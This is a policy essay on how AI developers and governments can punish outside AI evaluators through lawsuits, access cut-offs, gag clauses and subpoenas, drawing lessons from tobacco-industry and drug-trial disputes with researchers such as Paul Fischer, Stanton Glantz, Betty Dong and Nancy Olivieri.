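# Protecting independent AI auditors from legal and political retaliation

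## Who tests AI from outside, and how they can be punished

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence, people who do not work for the company that built an AI system test it or check the company's safety claims. They range from graduate students with an ordinary subscription to specialist organisations that examine a model before its release. According to *Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington policy group, people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. An evaluator, in the broad sense, is anyone outside the company who does this testing or checking. An auditor is an evaluator who measures a company against a stated standard, such as a law or the company's own safety policy.

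Companies and governments can both retaliate against evaluators whose findings they dislike. Retaliation means punishing a researcher for what they study or publish. Colleagues who see it happen adjust their own plans. The chilling effect is the research and speech that people, including those who were never targeted, give up for fear of punishment.

One reason for outside testing is that a company decides whether its model is safe enough to sell while it is racing rivals to sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Outsiders cannot check a company's safety judgment from published material. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), developers advertise their systems as safe based on in-house tests that they do not release in reproducible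 form. Brundage and colleagues also report that outside testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

An outside finding is credible only if the tester was independent, saw enough of the system to judge it, and could publish an unwelcome result. A flat fee isn't enough to make an auditor independent, because the auditor may still suspect that next year's contract depends on a favorable report. In late 2025, most evaluators had only the access that any customer had. Evaluators with more access tend to have less freedom to publish, because a company that opens its training records to an outsider will want a say in what the outsider publishes. The company has much less leverage over an evaluator who has only a customer subscription.

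### Four ways in

How testers get access largely settles who can punish them, and with what.

An *uninvited researcher* opens an account like anyone else and starts testing. The only agreement with the company is its terms of service, the contract every user accepts, and those terms often forbid what a safety test involves. Stanford HAI found that company policies in early 2025 did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (coax the model past its safeguards), even to assess threats to national security. The uninvited researcher has the great advantage of needing nobody's permission to begin or to publish, but much of the work may breach a contract from the first prompt.

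A *member of an access program* has applied and been accepted to a program run by an AI company. The company may give members free credits, early versions of a model, or permission to run tests that its terms otherwise forbid. It also writes the rules, chooses the members and can remove them.

An *evaluator under contract* negotiates directly with the developer and may see internal documents and an unreleased model. Apollo Research (2026), which does this work, says several frontier companies (the builders of the most capable models) have granted such access voluntarily. These companies can therefore stop granting it. The contracts are one-off and confidential, so readers of the resulting report rarely know what the evaluator agreed to leave out.

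An *auditor required by law* is in a different position, because the company cannot simply decline the audit. New York City passed a law in 2021 that mandates audits of AI hiring tools, though it seems too narrow to have changed much of what employers do, according to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. A legal mandate protects the audit better than it protects any particular auditor, because a company that may choose whom to hire can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

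One organisation can hold several of these positions at once, so it may lose a contract over a dispute about a report it wrote using public access. Government institutes also test models. Companies have little reason to sue these institutes, but the institutes' superiors can redirect them. The Associated Press reported that the White House was drawing closer to the US government's testing center, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, and that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

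### Lawsuits

The legal claims against a researcher differ most usefully in one respect, which is whether a true and careful report defeats them.

Truth defeats a claim for defamation, which is a false statement of fact, made to someone other than the person it concerns, that damages that person's reputation. Companies can sue for defamation too. In the United States, a company suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove the statement false. If the court regards the company as a public figure, the company must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In England, the defendant has to prove the statement true, so the same report can be safer to publish in Boston than in London. Opinion, such as calling a model "reckless", is mostly safe in both places. But evaluators mainly publish statements of fact, such as that a model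 gave dangerous instructions in 40 of 100 trials, so their legal risk comes mainly from mistakes in method.

Trade libel, the equivalent for products, is a false statement about the quality of what a company sells. The plaintiff usually has to show actual financial loss and that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was.

Truth is not a defense to a claim for breach of contract. A researcher who runs a test that the terms forbid has breached them even if every published figure is right, although the company may struggle to prove that the breach, rather than the unfavorable results, caused it any loss. Breach of confidence is the disclosure of information that someone received on the understanding that it would stay secret. It mostly threatens evaluators under contract, who receive secrets as part of the job.

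The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, dates from 1986. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. It began as a criminal law, and a 1994 amendment added civil suits, according to *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. To sue under the provisions most likely to apply to a researcher, a company must plead the unauthorised access and, in most cases, a loss of at least $5,000, according to a guide for litigants by the law firm Goodwin (2018).

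Researchers have feared the argument that running a test a company's terms forbid is unauthorised access, and therefore a federal offence rather than just a breach of contract. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that a bad purpose is not enough. It left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. A researcher who sends strange prompts through a paid account therefore seems to face less legal risk than one who opens a new account after the company has closed the last one.

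Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law, prohibits bypassing technical measures, such as encryption or a password check, that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so the law can apply to product testing. NTIA (2024), the US government's telecommunications policy agency, told the Copyright Office that the record contained many examples of access controls being misused for purposes unrelated to copyright, including by software vendors to resist research that could uncover flaws.

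Every three years, the Librarian of Congress adopts exemptions to Section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced the exemptions of October 2024. AI researchers had asked for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research, such as tests for biased or sexually explicit output. Their evidence, described in a filing by the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and academic researchers (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024), included an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and professionals said that fear of legal risk was holding back such work. The letter is good evidence that this fear is common, but not of how many studies it prevented.

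The researchers lost their bid for an exemption from section 1201. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the harms they described came from companies' control of online platforms and not from the section, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the refusal as partly good news, because the final rule also made clear that common techniques of AI trustworthiness research do not violate the section. The copyright statute therefore threatens AI researchers less than they had thought, but companies can still deny them access, and copyright officials have no power to prevent that.

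### Pressure that needs no lawsuit

The easiest way for a company to retaliate is to cut off a researcher's access. It can close an account, end a program membership or let a contract lapse, all without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) documented that AI developers' terms allowed them to terminate researchers' accounts without justification or appeal. A researcher who studies one company's model cannot get it from another supplier.

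A gag clause is a contract term that lets the company forbid, delay or edit what the evaluator publishes. Unlike everything else on this list, it works before publication, so outsiders see no dispute because no report has come out.

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and people who are not parties to the case can receive one. In US federal civil cases, a lawyer for one side can issue a subpoena without asking a judge. The recipient can object in court, but has to pay a lawyer to do so, and in the meantime does not know who will read candid emails from sources and colleagues.

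Companies can also put pressure on a researcher indirectly, by complaining to the university that employs her, the foundation that funds the project or the journal about to publish it. These institutions may give in to avoid trouble, even if they don't believe the complaint.

Governments can also punish auditors. A legislature or an agency can open an investigation and demand years of correspondence. A funding body can cancel a research grant or decline to renew it. Immigration authorities can refuse or revoke a foreign researcher's visa, which ends the work of anyone who lives in the country on that visa. Where auditors need a licence, as some US bills on AI propose, the licensing authority can revoke it and put the auditor out of business.

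### What one lawsuit costs a small evaluator

The numbers in this example are invented. Two people run an evaluation group on $400,000 a year. Each year there is a 5% chance that a company sues them over something they published, and a defence costs $600,000 even if they win. The expected cost is 0.05 × $600,000, or $30,000 a year. That is 7.5% of the budget, which looks like an unpleasant but affordable overhead.

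In a typical year the group pays nothing. In the year it is sued, it owes one and a half times its annual budget and closes. The founders therefore face a 5% chance each year of losing the organisation, which rises to about 23% over five years and 40% over ten. If they saved a tenth of the budget, $40,000 a year, they would need fifteen years to cover one defence, and the chance of a suit within that time is about 54%. A large company facing the same odds and the same bill could treat the risk as an average cost of $30,000 a year, because it would survive the year of the suit.

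The founders can also lower the 5% risk. Suppose leaving the most damaging result out of a report cuts it to 1%. The omission reduces their expected cost by $24,000 a year, but it will matter more to them that it removes four fifths of their risk of closing. The public bears the loss and never learns of the result. The company can cause this omission without winning or even filing a suit, as long as the founders believe it might. Brundage and colleagues similarly point out that auditors typically have far less capital than developers and may rationally turn down work on the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most valuable.

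### Telling retaliation from enforcement

Companies have interests that deserve protection, including their trade secrets. An evaluator can expose users' private data, publicise a security hole before anyone has patched it, or publish a wrong number. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried that people working inside the companies could carry proprietary information to rivals. That worry is reasonable, but a person with knowledge of such dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what matters for judging a model's risk.

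When a company or government acts against a researcher, the key question is whether it was responding to misconduct or to the finding. The action alone doesn't show which. Nobody can directly observe whether the response would have been the same if the same methods had produced a flattering result, but some indirect evidence is available. One sign is whether the company also acts against people who do the same thing but publish no criticism. Another is timing, since a company that knew of the conduct for months and objected only after the headlines should have to explain the delay. The remedy it seeks is also evidence, because deleting personal data, correcting an error or waiting for a patch would each address a specific harm, while a demand for silence generally would not.

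When a company acts against someone who tests its AI, its choice of whom to pursue is better evidence of retaliation than whether that researcher broke a rule. Where the terms of service prohibit safety research itself, nearly every safety researcher has broken them, so the company can always point to a genuine breach by the one whose report hurt it.

Responding to an evaluator with criticism is not retaliation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described attacks on evaluators, including individuals at the nonprofit METR, for their closeness to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement focused largely on AI risk. One lead investigator of an incident involving OpenAI is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs, and a spokesperson said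 that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. Such questions bear on an evaluator's independence, and the evaluator ought to answer them. They would be used to retaliate if, for example, an official cancelled an evaluator's grant over ties that had never been penalized in a friendlier grantee.

A punishment can also have both retaliatory and legitimate motives, and US constitutional law has a test for such cases when the government is the one punishing. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had given a radio station a memo about teachers' dress and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that the board could escape liability by showing that it would have made the same decision without the teacher's contact with the radio station. The burden of answering the counterfactual question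 therefore falls on the party that imposed the punishment.

In 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Department of Defense had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic, according to Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for EFF, which had filed briefs supporting the company. The department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of people in the United States. The court did not decide whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are themselves protected speech. An evaluator whom the government punished for publishing a report would probably have less difficulty on that point, since publishing a report is clearly speech.

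The First Amendment restrains only governments. A private company usually breaks no law when it closes a critic's account because of her criticism.

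## Tobacco companies and smoking researchers

Unlike AI companies, tobacco companies could not hinder researchers by closing their accounts. Scientists who studied smoking needed nothing from the manufacturers, so a company that wanted to make their work harder had to use courts, public-records laws or legislators. From the 1980s to 2011, cigarette makers used all three, often against scientists who were not parties to any lawsuit. Judges wrote opinions in several of the disputes, and many of the companies' internal memos later became public, so readers can compare what a company told a court it needed with what it asked for.

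### Joe Camel and the children's names

R.J. Reynolds advertised Camel cigarettes with a cartoon character, Old Joe, better known as Joe Camel. Paul Fischer, a family physician at the Medical College of Georgia, and his colleagues tested whether young children knew what the character advertised. For *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years* (Fischer, Schwartz et al., 1991), they gave 229 children from ten preschools in Augusta and Atlanta 22 brand logo cards, one at a time, to match with 12 products pictured on a board. Overall, 51% of the children matched Old Joe with the cigarette, compared with about 8% expected from guessing. The share rose from 30% of three-year-olds to 91% of six-year-olds. The six-year-olds recognized him about as well as they recognized the Disney Channel's logo.

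The study had obvious limits, all of which a critic could find in the article published in the medical journal JAMA. The preschools were a convenience sample, and only 23 of the children were six years old, so the famous 91% represents 21 children. The study measured recognition, and Fischer and his co-authors wrote that nobody could predict from it how the advertising would affect later smoking.

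Fischer (1996) recounts in *Science and Subpoenas* that the chief executive of R.J. Reynolds told USA Today in March 1992 that Fischer's sample was 23 people, which was the number of six-year-olds in it. On March 27 the company served Fischer with a subpoena. It wanted the names and telephone numbers of all the children, every draft and note, all correspondence about the research, and background information on the interviewers and consultants. A spokeswoman said the company intended to contact the participants because scientists had sometimes reported research they never did.

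Fischer had no part in the lawsuit behind the subpoena. Janet Mangini had sued Reynolds in California for putting Joe Camel on promotional goods, such as caps and T-shirts, without a health warning. Her complaint quoted two other articles from the same issue of JAMA, but not his.

Fischer had promised the parents confidentiality in writing and expected his college to defend the promise. One of the college's lawyers had told the state attorney general's office that Fischer's fear of harassment was well founded. But the attorney general, who represented the college, held that the state's Open Records Act was the controlling law. The college gave Fischer no legal help, and he hired his own lawyer.

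A county judge blocked the subpoena in April 1992, and the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld that decision in February 1993 (*R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. Fischer*). Reynolds had argued that it was entitled to question Fischer because Mangini might call a witness who might rely on his findings. The court replied that her claim was about missing warnings, so the advertising's effect on children was not at issue. Because Fischer won on relevance alone, the judges did not have to decide whether the law protects research data or promises made to research subjects. He might well have lost if Mangini had sued over advertising to children.

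The victory lasted about a month. A college lawyer told a local newspaper that the Open Records Act would have required the college to release the files, and Reynolds then requested them under that act, this time without the children's names. The company had accepted in its appeal brief that the act did not cover these records, because no state money had paid for the study. Fischer had 48 hours to comply. By his account, a college lawyer said the college would suspend him if he refused, and its president said the attorney general would have him arrested.

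Fischer deposited the files with the court instead. The college and the attorney general then supported Reynolds's effort to get them. Fischer resigned in December 1993 and went into private practice. In July 1994 a judge released the files to a Reynolds lawyer before Fischer had heard of the order, so it was too late to stop the release by appealing.

The children's names were better protected by then, because Georgia had amended the act in 1993 to exclude the names of research participants. Federal rules had protected them less. An office of the National Institutes of Health objected that the college was breaking its agreement with the federal health department by insisting on releasing the names. In response, the college and the department signed a new agreement that applied the federal confidentiality rules only to federally funded studies, which excluded Fischer's.

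A researcher's correspondence can be more useful to a company than the research data. Joseph DiFranza, lead author on another of the JAMA articles, received a similar subpoena and complied. In one letter to a colleague, he had mentioned an idea for a project that would supply "a couple of smoking guns" for the national media. Reynolds gave the letter to the press and claimed that it proved bias and fraud. DiFranza's employer, the University of Massachusetts, also received a letter accusing him of fraud and opened misconduct hearings, which eventually cleared him. The phrase shows that DiFranza expected a certain result and wanted publicity for it, but it has no bearing on whether he counted correctly.

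### Whether a defendant can check the data

The companies had a respectable argument that if a plaintiff's expert relies on a study to show that a product kills people, the defendant should be able to look for mistakes in that study, even if the scientist would rather get on with other work. This argument was strongest in the case of Irving Selikoff, a professor at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York. Selikoff had followed thousands of asbestos workers and concluded that smoking and asbestos together multiplied the risk of cancer, rather than adding one risk to the other. People suing tobacco companies over lung cancer were expected to rely heavily on his work.

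In 1986 Reynolds subpoenaed nearly all the material behind three of Selikoff's articles, for use in a California lawsuit in which he was neither a party nor a witness. The New York Supreme Court, a trial court, found that the demand covered 324 linear feet of files. The 18,170 people in the research had cooperated in return for promises of confidentiality, and Selikoff and his colleagues would have needed more than 1,000 hours to remove identifying details. Reynolds had also conceded in its own papers that it did not need "the mass of material" to evaluate the studies' conclusions. The judge cancelled the subpoenas in 1987.

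Reynolds returned with two other manufacturers and a smaller request. They wanted the computer tapes, the code books needed to read them, blank questionnaires and documents explaining the methods, but no data from after the periods that two of the published articles covered. A federal judge ordered Mount Sinai and the American Cancer Society, which also held data, to comply. When they refused, he held them in contempt and set a penalty of $500 a day, which he suspended while they appealed. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in *Mount Sinai School of Medicine v. American Tobacco Company* (1989). It reasoned that Selikoff had already published his findings, that other people could do much of the redaction, and that repeating his research would take far too long (one of the studies had run from 1961 to 1977).

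Under the order, Mount Sinai could strike out names, street addresses, towns, employers, social security numbers and union registration numbers. It had to leave in each worker's county and exact dates of birth and death, although it had asked to give the dates only by decade. The appeals court admitted that the companies might still be able to work out who some of the workers were, so it relied partly on the companies' obedience to protect the workers' privacy. Everyone who saw the data had to sign an undertaking not to try to identify anyone, and a court could punish anyone who broke it.

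Mount Sinai's lawyers told the judges that some 40 other subpoenas for the same data were outstanding. The judges conceded that repeated demands could become unduly burdensome, and suggested a central repository that all litigants could use. The demands continued after Selikoff's death. In March 2009 Kentile Floors, a defendant in asbestos litigation, served another subpoena that it said covered his papers, according to a ruling published by the New York Courts. *Protecting the Privacy of Scientists Physicians*, by the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, reported that the judge found this request, too, "sweeping and indiscriminate".

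The right to check data explains the second set of Selikoff subpoenas quite well, but not the first set or the demand on Fischer. Testing whether three-year-olds recognise a cartoon camel does not require a scientist's letters or the names of his consultants. Fischer estimated that Reynolds could have repeated his study in several weeks for a few thousand dollars, and others did comparable work without his files. The trade magazine Advertising Age, which at first had reservations about the JAMA research, commissioned its own and found that the Camel campaign was reaching young people very effectively, especially those under 13. *The Relationship between Cartoon Trade Character Recognition and Attitude toward Product Category* (1995) also found high recognition of Joe Camel among children aged three to six.

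Replication protected Fischer's finding but not his job. It also suggests that a reasonable test for a subpoena is whether the company could check the result another way. Much AI evaluation resembles Fischer's study more than Selikoff's. A developer that has the evaluator's prompts and scoring rules, and still has the version of the model that was tested, can rerun the test itself, so it would struggle to justify demanding the evaluator's email to check the results.

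Some demands had nothing to do with checking a study. In late 2001, the US Justice Department was suing the largest tobacco companies for deceiving the public about the risks of smoking, and the companies subpoenaed ten universities. *Tobacco Industry Seeks Academic Data to Fight Lawsuit* (California Healthline), citing the New York Times, described the material they wanted as half a century's worth of documents, notes and personal files. A University of California lawyer told the Daily Bruin (2002), a student newspaper, that the companies probably wanted to show that they had not misled the government, because it already had the information from other sources. That is a legitimate defence, but it depends on what the government knew, and professors' personal files are unlikely to show that.

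### Leaked papers and a federal grant

In May 1994 an anonymous sender mailed Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, about 4,000 pages of internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. The documents showed that the companies had known since at least the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive and that smoking probably caused cancer (Glantz 1996, *Stubbing out the truth*). Brown and Williamson first subpoenaed Richard Daynard, a law professor in Boston, because it wrongly guessed that he had the documents. Daynard fought the subpoena for several months until it was dismissed.

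Glantz had meanwhile given the documents to his university's library. When Brown and Williamson found out in early 1995, it demanded them back, asked for the records of who had read them, and sent private investigators to watch the archive. The company had some grounds for wanting the papers back, since it said they were stolen and they included confidential legal memos. But it had no obvious legitimate use for a list of readers, which California law keeps private.

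The University of California refused both demands, and Brown and Williamson sued. The university argued that it had done nothing wrong and that free speech and the public interest required the library to make the documents available. It had won by July 1995, and it then put the documents on the internet. Fischer and Glantz both worked for state universities and angered a cigarette company, and much of the difference in what happened to them depended on whether their university's lawyers supported them.

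Glantz had good university lawyers, but they could not protect him from publishers' caution. More than 30 publishers turned down his team's book about the documents. Some found it dull or too technical. Others were keen until their lawyers advised that the tobacco companies could not win a libel suit, but that getting even a frivolous one dismissed could be expensive. The university's press eventually published the book, and nobody sued.

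Congress posed a different threat, because a university's lawyers cannot make legislators fund a study. In 1994 the National Cancer Institute awarded Glantz $598,686 over three years. One of the project's five parts compared tobacco companies' donations to state legislators with the legislators' votes. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) reconstructs the campaign against this grant from about 500 documents in industry archives. A Philip Morris draft headed "Action Plan: Scientists" named the grant and proposed using allies on congressional committees to warn health agencies that funding "sloppy tobacco research" was no longer "cost-free".

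In March 1995, a newspaper advertisement attacked Glantz's grant in the name of a group called the 130/10 Club. The club's operator also ran a smokers' organization that Philip Morris had helped fund, though the company denied any involvement. That July, the House Appropriations Committee wrote in a report that research like his did not belong at the National Cancer Institute, and the House passed the related spending bill on August 4.

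Glantz is not a neutral source on his own case, and events can match a plan without the planner having caused them. The internal memos are better evidence. Within days of the House vote, Philip Morris's Washington office was asking who in the Senate could "push what we got in the House".

Glantz wrote in 1996 that Congress had backed down after scientists and health charities protested, but his later article shows a more mixed result. In April 1996 the cancer institute's director told the House subcommittee that the institute had stopped funding the part about campaign contributions. Glantz kept the money for his other work, and the American Cancer Society gave him $74,000 to finish the part that Congress disliked. The research survived, but legislators still got a federal agency to drop a study of legislators.

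The pressure continued in 1997, when a new group called Californians for Scientific Integrity sued the university over a study in which Glantz had found that smoking bans did not hurt restaurant sales. A public relations firm had created a smokers' group for Philip Morris, and that group's president recruited the members of Californians for Scientific Integrity, promising that joining would cost them nothing. A court dismissed the suit that November, but by then university staff had put substantial time into depositions and filings.

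### Philip Morris and the University of Stirling

A public-records request is easier to make than a subpoena because it requires no lawsuit and usually no stated reason. An American smokers' group had used one to obtain Glantz's grant application, which then reached Reynolds. In the mid-1990s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, called such requests to US states "our most useful means of gathering information about our opposition", according to TobaccoTactics' *Freedom of Information Requests*.

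In September 2009 the London law firm Clifford Chance asked the University of Stirling in Scotland for all the primary data from its research on teenage smoking, along with questionnaires, interviewers' instructions and data files, according to TobaccoTactics' *FOI*. The request was invalid because the firm did not name its client. The Independent's *Philip Morris seeking confidential research* reported that the client was Philip Morris International, which then made two requests in its own name. The data included interviews with more than 5,500 people aged 11 to 16, according to The Scientist's *Tobacco Company Versus Academia*.

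In one of the new requests, in August 2010, Philip Morris sought everything the university held on a study of plain cigarette packets. The company said it wanted to examine the project's rigour and objectivity, and that plain packaging, which the British government was considering, would have major implications for its brand. It also told The Independent that confidential information about individuals should not be disclosed. These are reasonable points, and a company facing a new regulation has an interest in checking the evidence, much like a defendant in court. But Philip Morris had asked for notes of meetings and telephone calls as well as data and methods.

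The university refused the request as vexatious, a legal term that includes requests that are designed to disrupt or have the effect of harassing. It submitted articles about tobacco companies' use of records laws in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In *Decision 129/2011 Philip Morris International and the University of Stirling* (2011), the Scottish Information Commissioner accepted that the request would place a significant burden on a small team with tight deadlines, but still ruled for Philip Morris. He gave the articles very limited weight because they concerned other requests under other countries' laws, and he criticised the university for trying to narrow the request under the guise of clarifying it. Three weeks later, he reached the same conclusion about the request for survey data, in *Decision 142/2011 Philip Morris International and the University of Stirling* (2011).

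Under the Commissioner's test, the university had to show more than a heavy burden to prove a request vexatious, such as that the request was designed to disrupt its work, had the effect of harassing it or was manifestly unreasonable. Stirling did not persuade him on any of these points, and its evidence of an intent to disrupt was mostly about the industry's conduct elsewhere. It could more simply have refused because of the cost. Scottish authorities did not have to answer a request that would cost more than £600, and the university had estimated the cost of the plain-packaging request at £913.75. After the rulings it refused again, this time because of the expense, according to Clear The Air (2011), an anti-smoking campaign in Hong Kong. A cost limit lets a university refuse a request without having to show that it is vexatious, but the protection is weak because the company can submit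 a smaller request.

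## Drug and device companies and clinical researchers

Cigarette makers had to go through courts and legislators because they had not funded the research that troubled them. A drug company usually funds the trial of its own drug, so it can write control over the results into the contract before the trial begins. An AI developer that hires an evaluator can do the same.

In a typical trial, a company, the sponsor, supplies the drug and the money, while doctors recruit and treat the patients. If the trial covers many hospitals, each doctor sees only a fraction of the patients, and the sponsor often holds the combined data. The contract may also let the sponsor review a draft article, insist on changes, delay or forbid publication, or stop the trial early.

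Companies have ordinary reasons for some of this control. A company may need to file a patent application before an article discloses its invention, and a hospital that rushes to publish its own results can mislead readers about the whole trial. A short delay gives the company time to file, and an agreement to publish the combined results before any single hospital's addresses the second problem, so neither requires a permanent veto.

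### Betty Dong and Synthroid

Synthroid was the dominant brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone. In 1987 its maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three competing products. Dong had recently published a letter that favored Synthroid, and both she and Flint expected the new study to favor it too, according to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial by a deputy editor of JAMA. The contract she signed in May 1988 said that her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint.

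By the end of 1990, Dong had found that all four products were equivalent. She and her colleagues calculated that switching patients from Synthroid to the others might save $356 million a year. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. It sent complaints to the chancellor, every vice chancellor and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and in August 1994 UCSF told Boots there was no reason to suppress the paper.

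JAMA accepted the paper and scheduled it for January 25, 1995, but Dong withdrew it on January 13, just after a university lawyer told her that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued. An earlier university lawyer had reviewed the same contract and said that it would not prevent publication and that the university would defend her, according to the consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*. The possible damages had since grown because Boots was about to sell its drug business. BASF bought the business in March for $1.4 billion and made it part of a subsidiary, Knoll.

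Company employees then published Dong's data, without crediting her team, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They adjusted the results for patients' pre-treatment hormone levels and concluded that the products were not interchangeable. Dong's team had rejected that adjustment, partly because it produced negative hormone values.

Press coverage and FDA action led to the paper's publication. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. That November, the FDA wrote to Knoll that its promotion of Synthroid had broken the law and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Later that month, Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper, and JAMA published it in April 1997, along with a letter from Knoll disputing its conclusions. Rennie conceded that a critic could fairly point out that some individual patients' readings had differed between products, even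 though the averages were similar.

No court ruled on the clause. The University of California's own rules forbade such vetoes and gave a sponsor 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if it was filing a patent. Rennie argued that the university could have asked a judge to declare the clause unreasonable, because the company had known it was hiring academics with a duty to publish. Dong's team was reluctant to go to court because it feared a long case and still expected to face any later lawsuit alone.

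### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

The Canadian drug maker Apotex threatened Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, over data that no confidentiality clause covered. Olivieri treated patients with thalassemia, an inherited disease that can require regular transfusions. The transfusions overload patients' organs with iron, and she was testing whether the drug deferiprone could remove it. Apotex sponsored two of her trials.

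The 1993 contract for one trial required all information to "remain secret and confidential" until a year after the contract ended. The 1995 contract for the other, a long-term trial, had no such requirement, according to *The Olivieri Report* (2001), from an inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers.

By early 1996, the drug seemed to be losing its effect in 12 of the 19 patients in the long-term trial. Apotex disagreed and thought about 75% of the patients were responding adequately. The hospital's research ethics board directed Olivieri to inform the patients. When she moved to do so on May 24, Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else. Apotex called the dispute a scientific disagreement, and it may have been one. But as CAUT pointed out, a doctor with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk has to tell trial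 participants even if other scientists disagree, because participants who haven't been told have not given informed consent to continue.

Olivieri did inform her patients. In February 1997 she identified a second risk, that the drug might worsen scarring of the liver, and she told patients and regulators about that too, despite further legal warnings. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, a doctors' mutual defence organisation, gave her legal support for the first two years. Its lawyers' main job was to limit her legal exposure, not to help her publish.

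University of Toronto officials acknowledged that Apotex was acting inappropriately, but until 1999 they did little more than ask it to stop. The university was negotiating a donation from Apotex at the time. In spring 1998 the two sides agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals, which would have been the largest gift the university had ever received. The negotiations gave the university's leaders a strong reason to avoid a fight with Apotex, though they do not prove that this is why the university did so little.

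In 1998 the hospital hired Arnold Naimark, a former president of the University of Manitoba, to review the affair. Olivieri declined to take part, and Naimark reported that she had failed to tell the ethics board about the second risk in time. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as director of her clinical program and ordered her and three supporters not to discuss their concerns publicly. Apotex was not the only source of the hostility, since she had also been fighting the administrators over plans to move sickle-cell patients to other hospitals. Foreign scientists, two faculty associations and the university's president intervened. Within three weeks, the hospital restored her authority and promised for the first time to support her financially if Apotex sued.

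The CAUT inquiry contradicted Naimark in 2001. It found that the patients were no longer in a trial when the second risk emerged, so Olivieri had no duty to report it to the ethics board. Naimark had not seen the 1995 contract. He had also relied on testimony from Gideon Koren, Olivieri's co-investigator, who was sending anonymous letters disparaging her and her supporters. Koren denied writing them until DNA evidence identified him.

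Both inquiries had awkward ties. Apotex had donated to Naimark's university while he was its president, according to McMaster University's *The Greatest Academic Scandal of Our Era*. CAUT had passed a resolution deploring the hospital's conduct before its inquiry began, although the inquiry's three members worked unpaid and criticised CAUT for intervening too late.

Ontario's medical regulator, to which the hospital had sent allegations against Olivieri, gave a more independent judgment. In December 2001, after consulting a panel of specialists, its complaints committee decided that "no action is warranted" and called her advice that patients have liver biopsies "commendable". Thompson, Baird and Downie (2002), who had also written the CAUT report, quoted that decision in *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*. They added that Naimark and his co-reviewers still maintained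 that the trials had continued without Apotex, but had found no conclusive evidence for the reporting duty.

Olivieri and Apotex had also sued each other for defamation. They settled in 2004, when Apotex agreed to pay her $800,000 and she agreed not to "disparage" the company or the drug. Apotex then refused to carry out the settlement, saying she had broken that promise. Ontario's Court of Appeal found "very little evidence" of this, according to CAUT's *Apotex Inc. a corporation above the courts*. In November 2008 a judge ordered Apotex to comply, but the company had already filed a new suit. CAUT's *An attack on academic freedom* (2008) reported that Apotex's examples of disparagement included a Wikipedia article that somebody else had written. The settlement had given Apotex a contractual right to restrict Olivieri's speech, a right it never had over the data from the long-term trial.

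Deferiprone's merits remain disputed. The FDA approved it in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate. *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity* (2019), which Olivieri co-wrote, reported new liver dysfunction in 65% of patients who took the drug at a Toronto clinic, but a study of past records cannot show that the drug caused every case.

### James Kahn and the HIV vaccine

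UCSF behaved differently in its next prominent dispute. James Kahn of UCSF and colleagues at Harvard had tested Remune, a vaccine meant to strengthen the immune response of people who already had HIV, in 2,527 patients. It did not slow their disease. The sponsor, Immune Response, tried to block publication, but the researchers published in JAMA on November 1, 2000. UCSF (2000) announced the result under a headline that mentioned the sponsor's objections.

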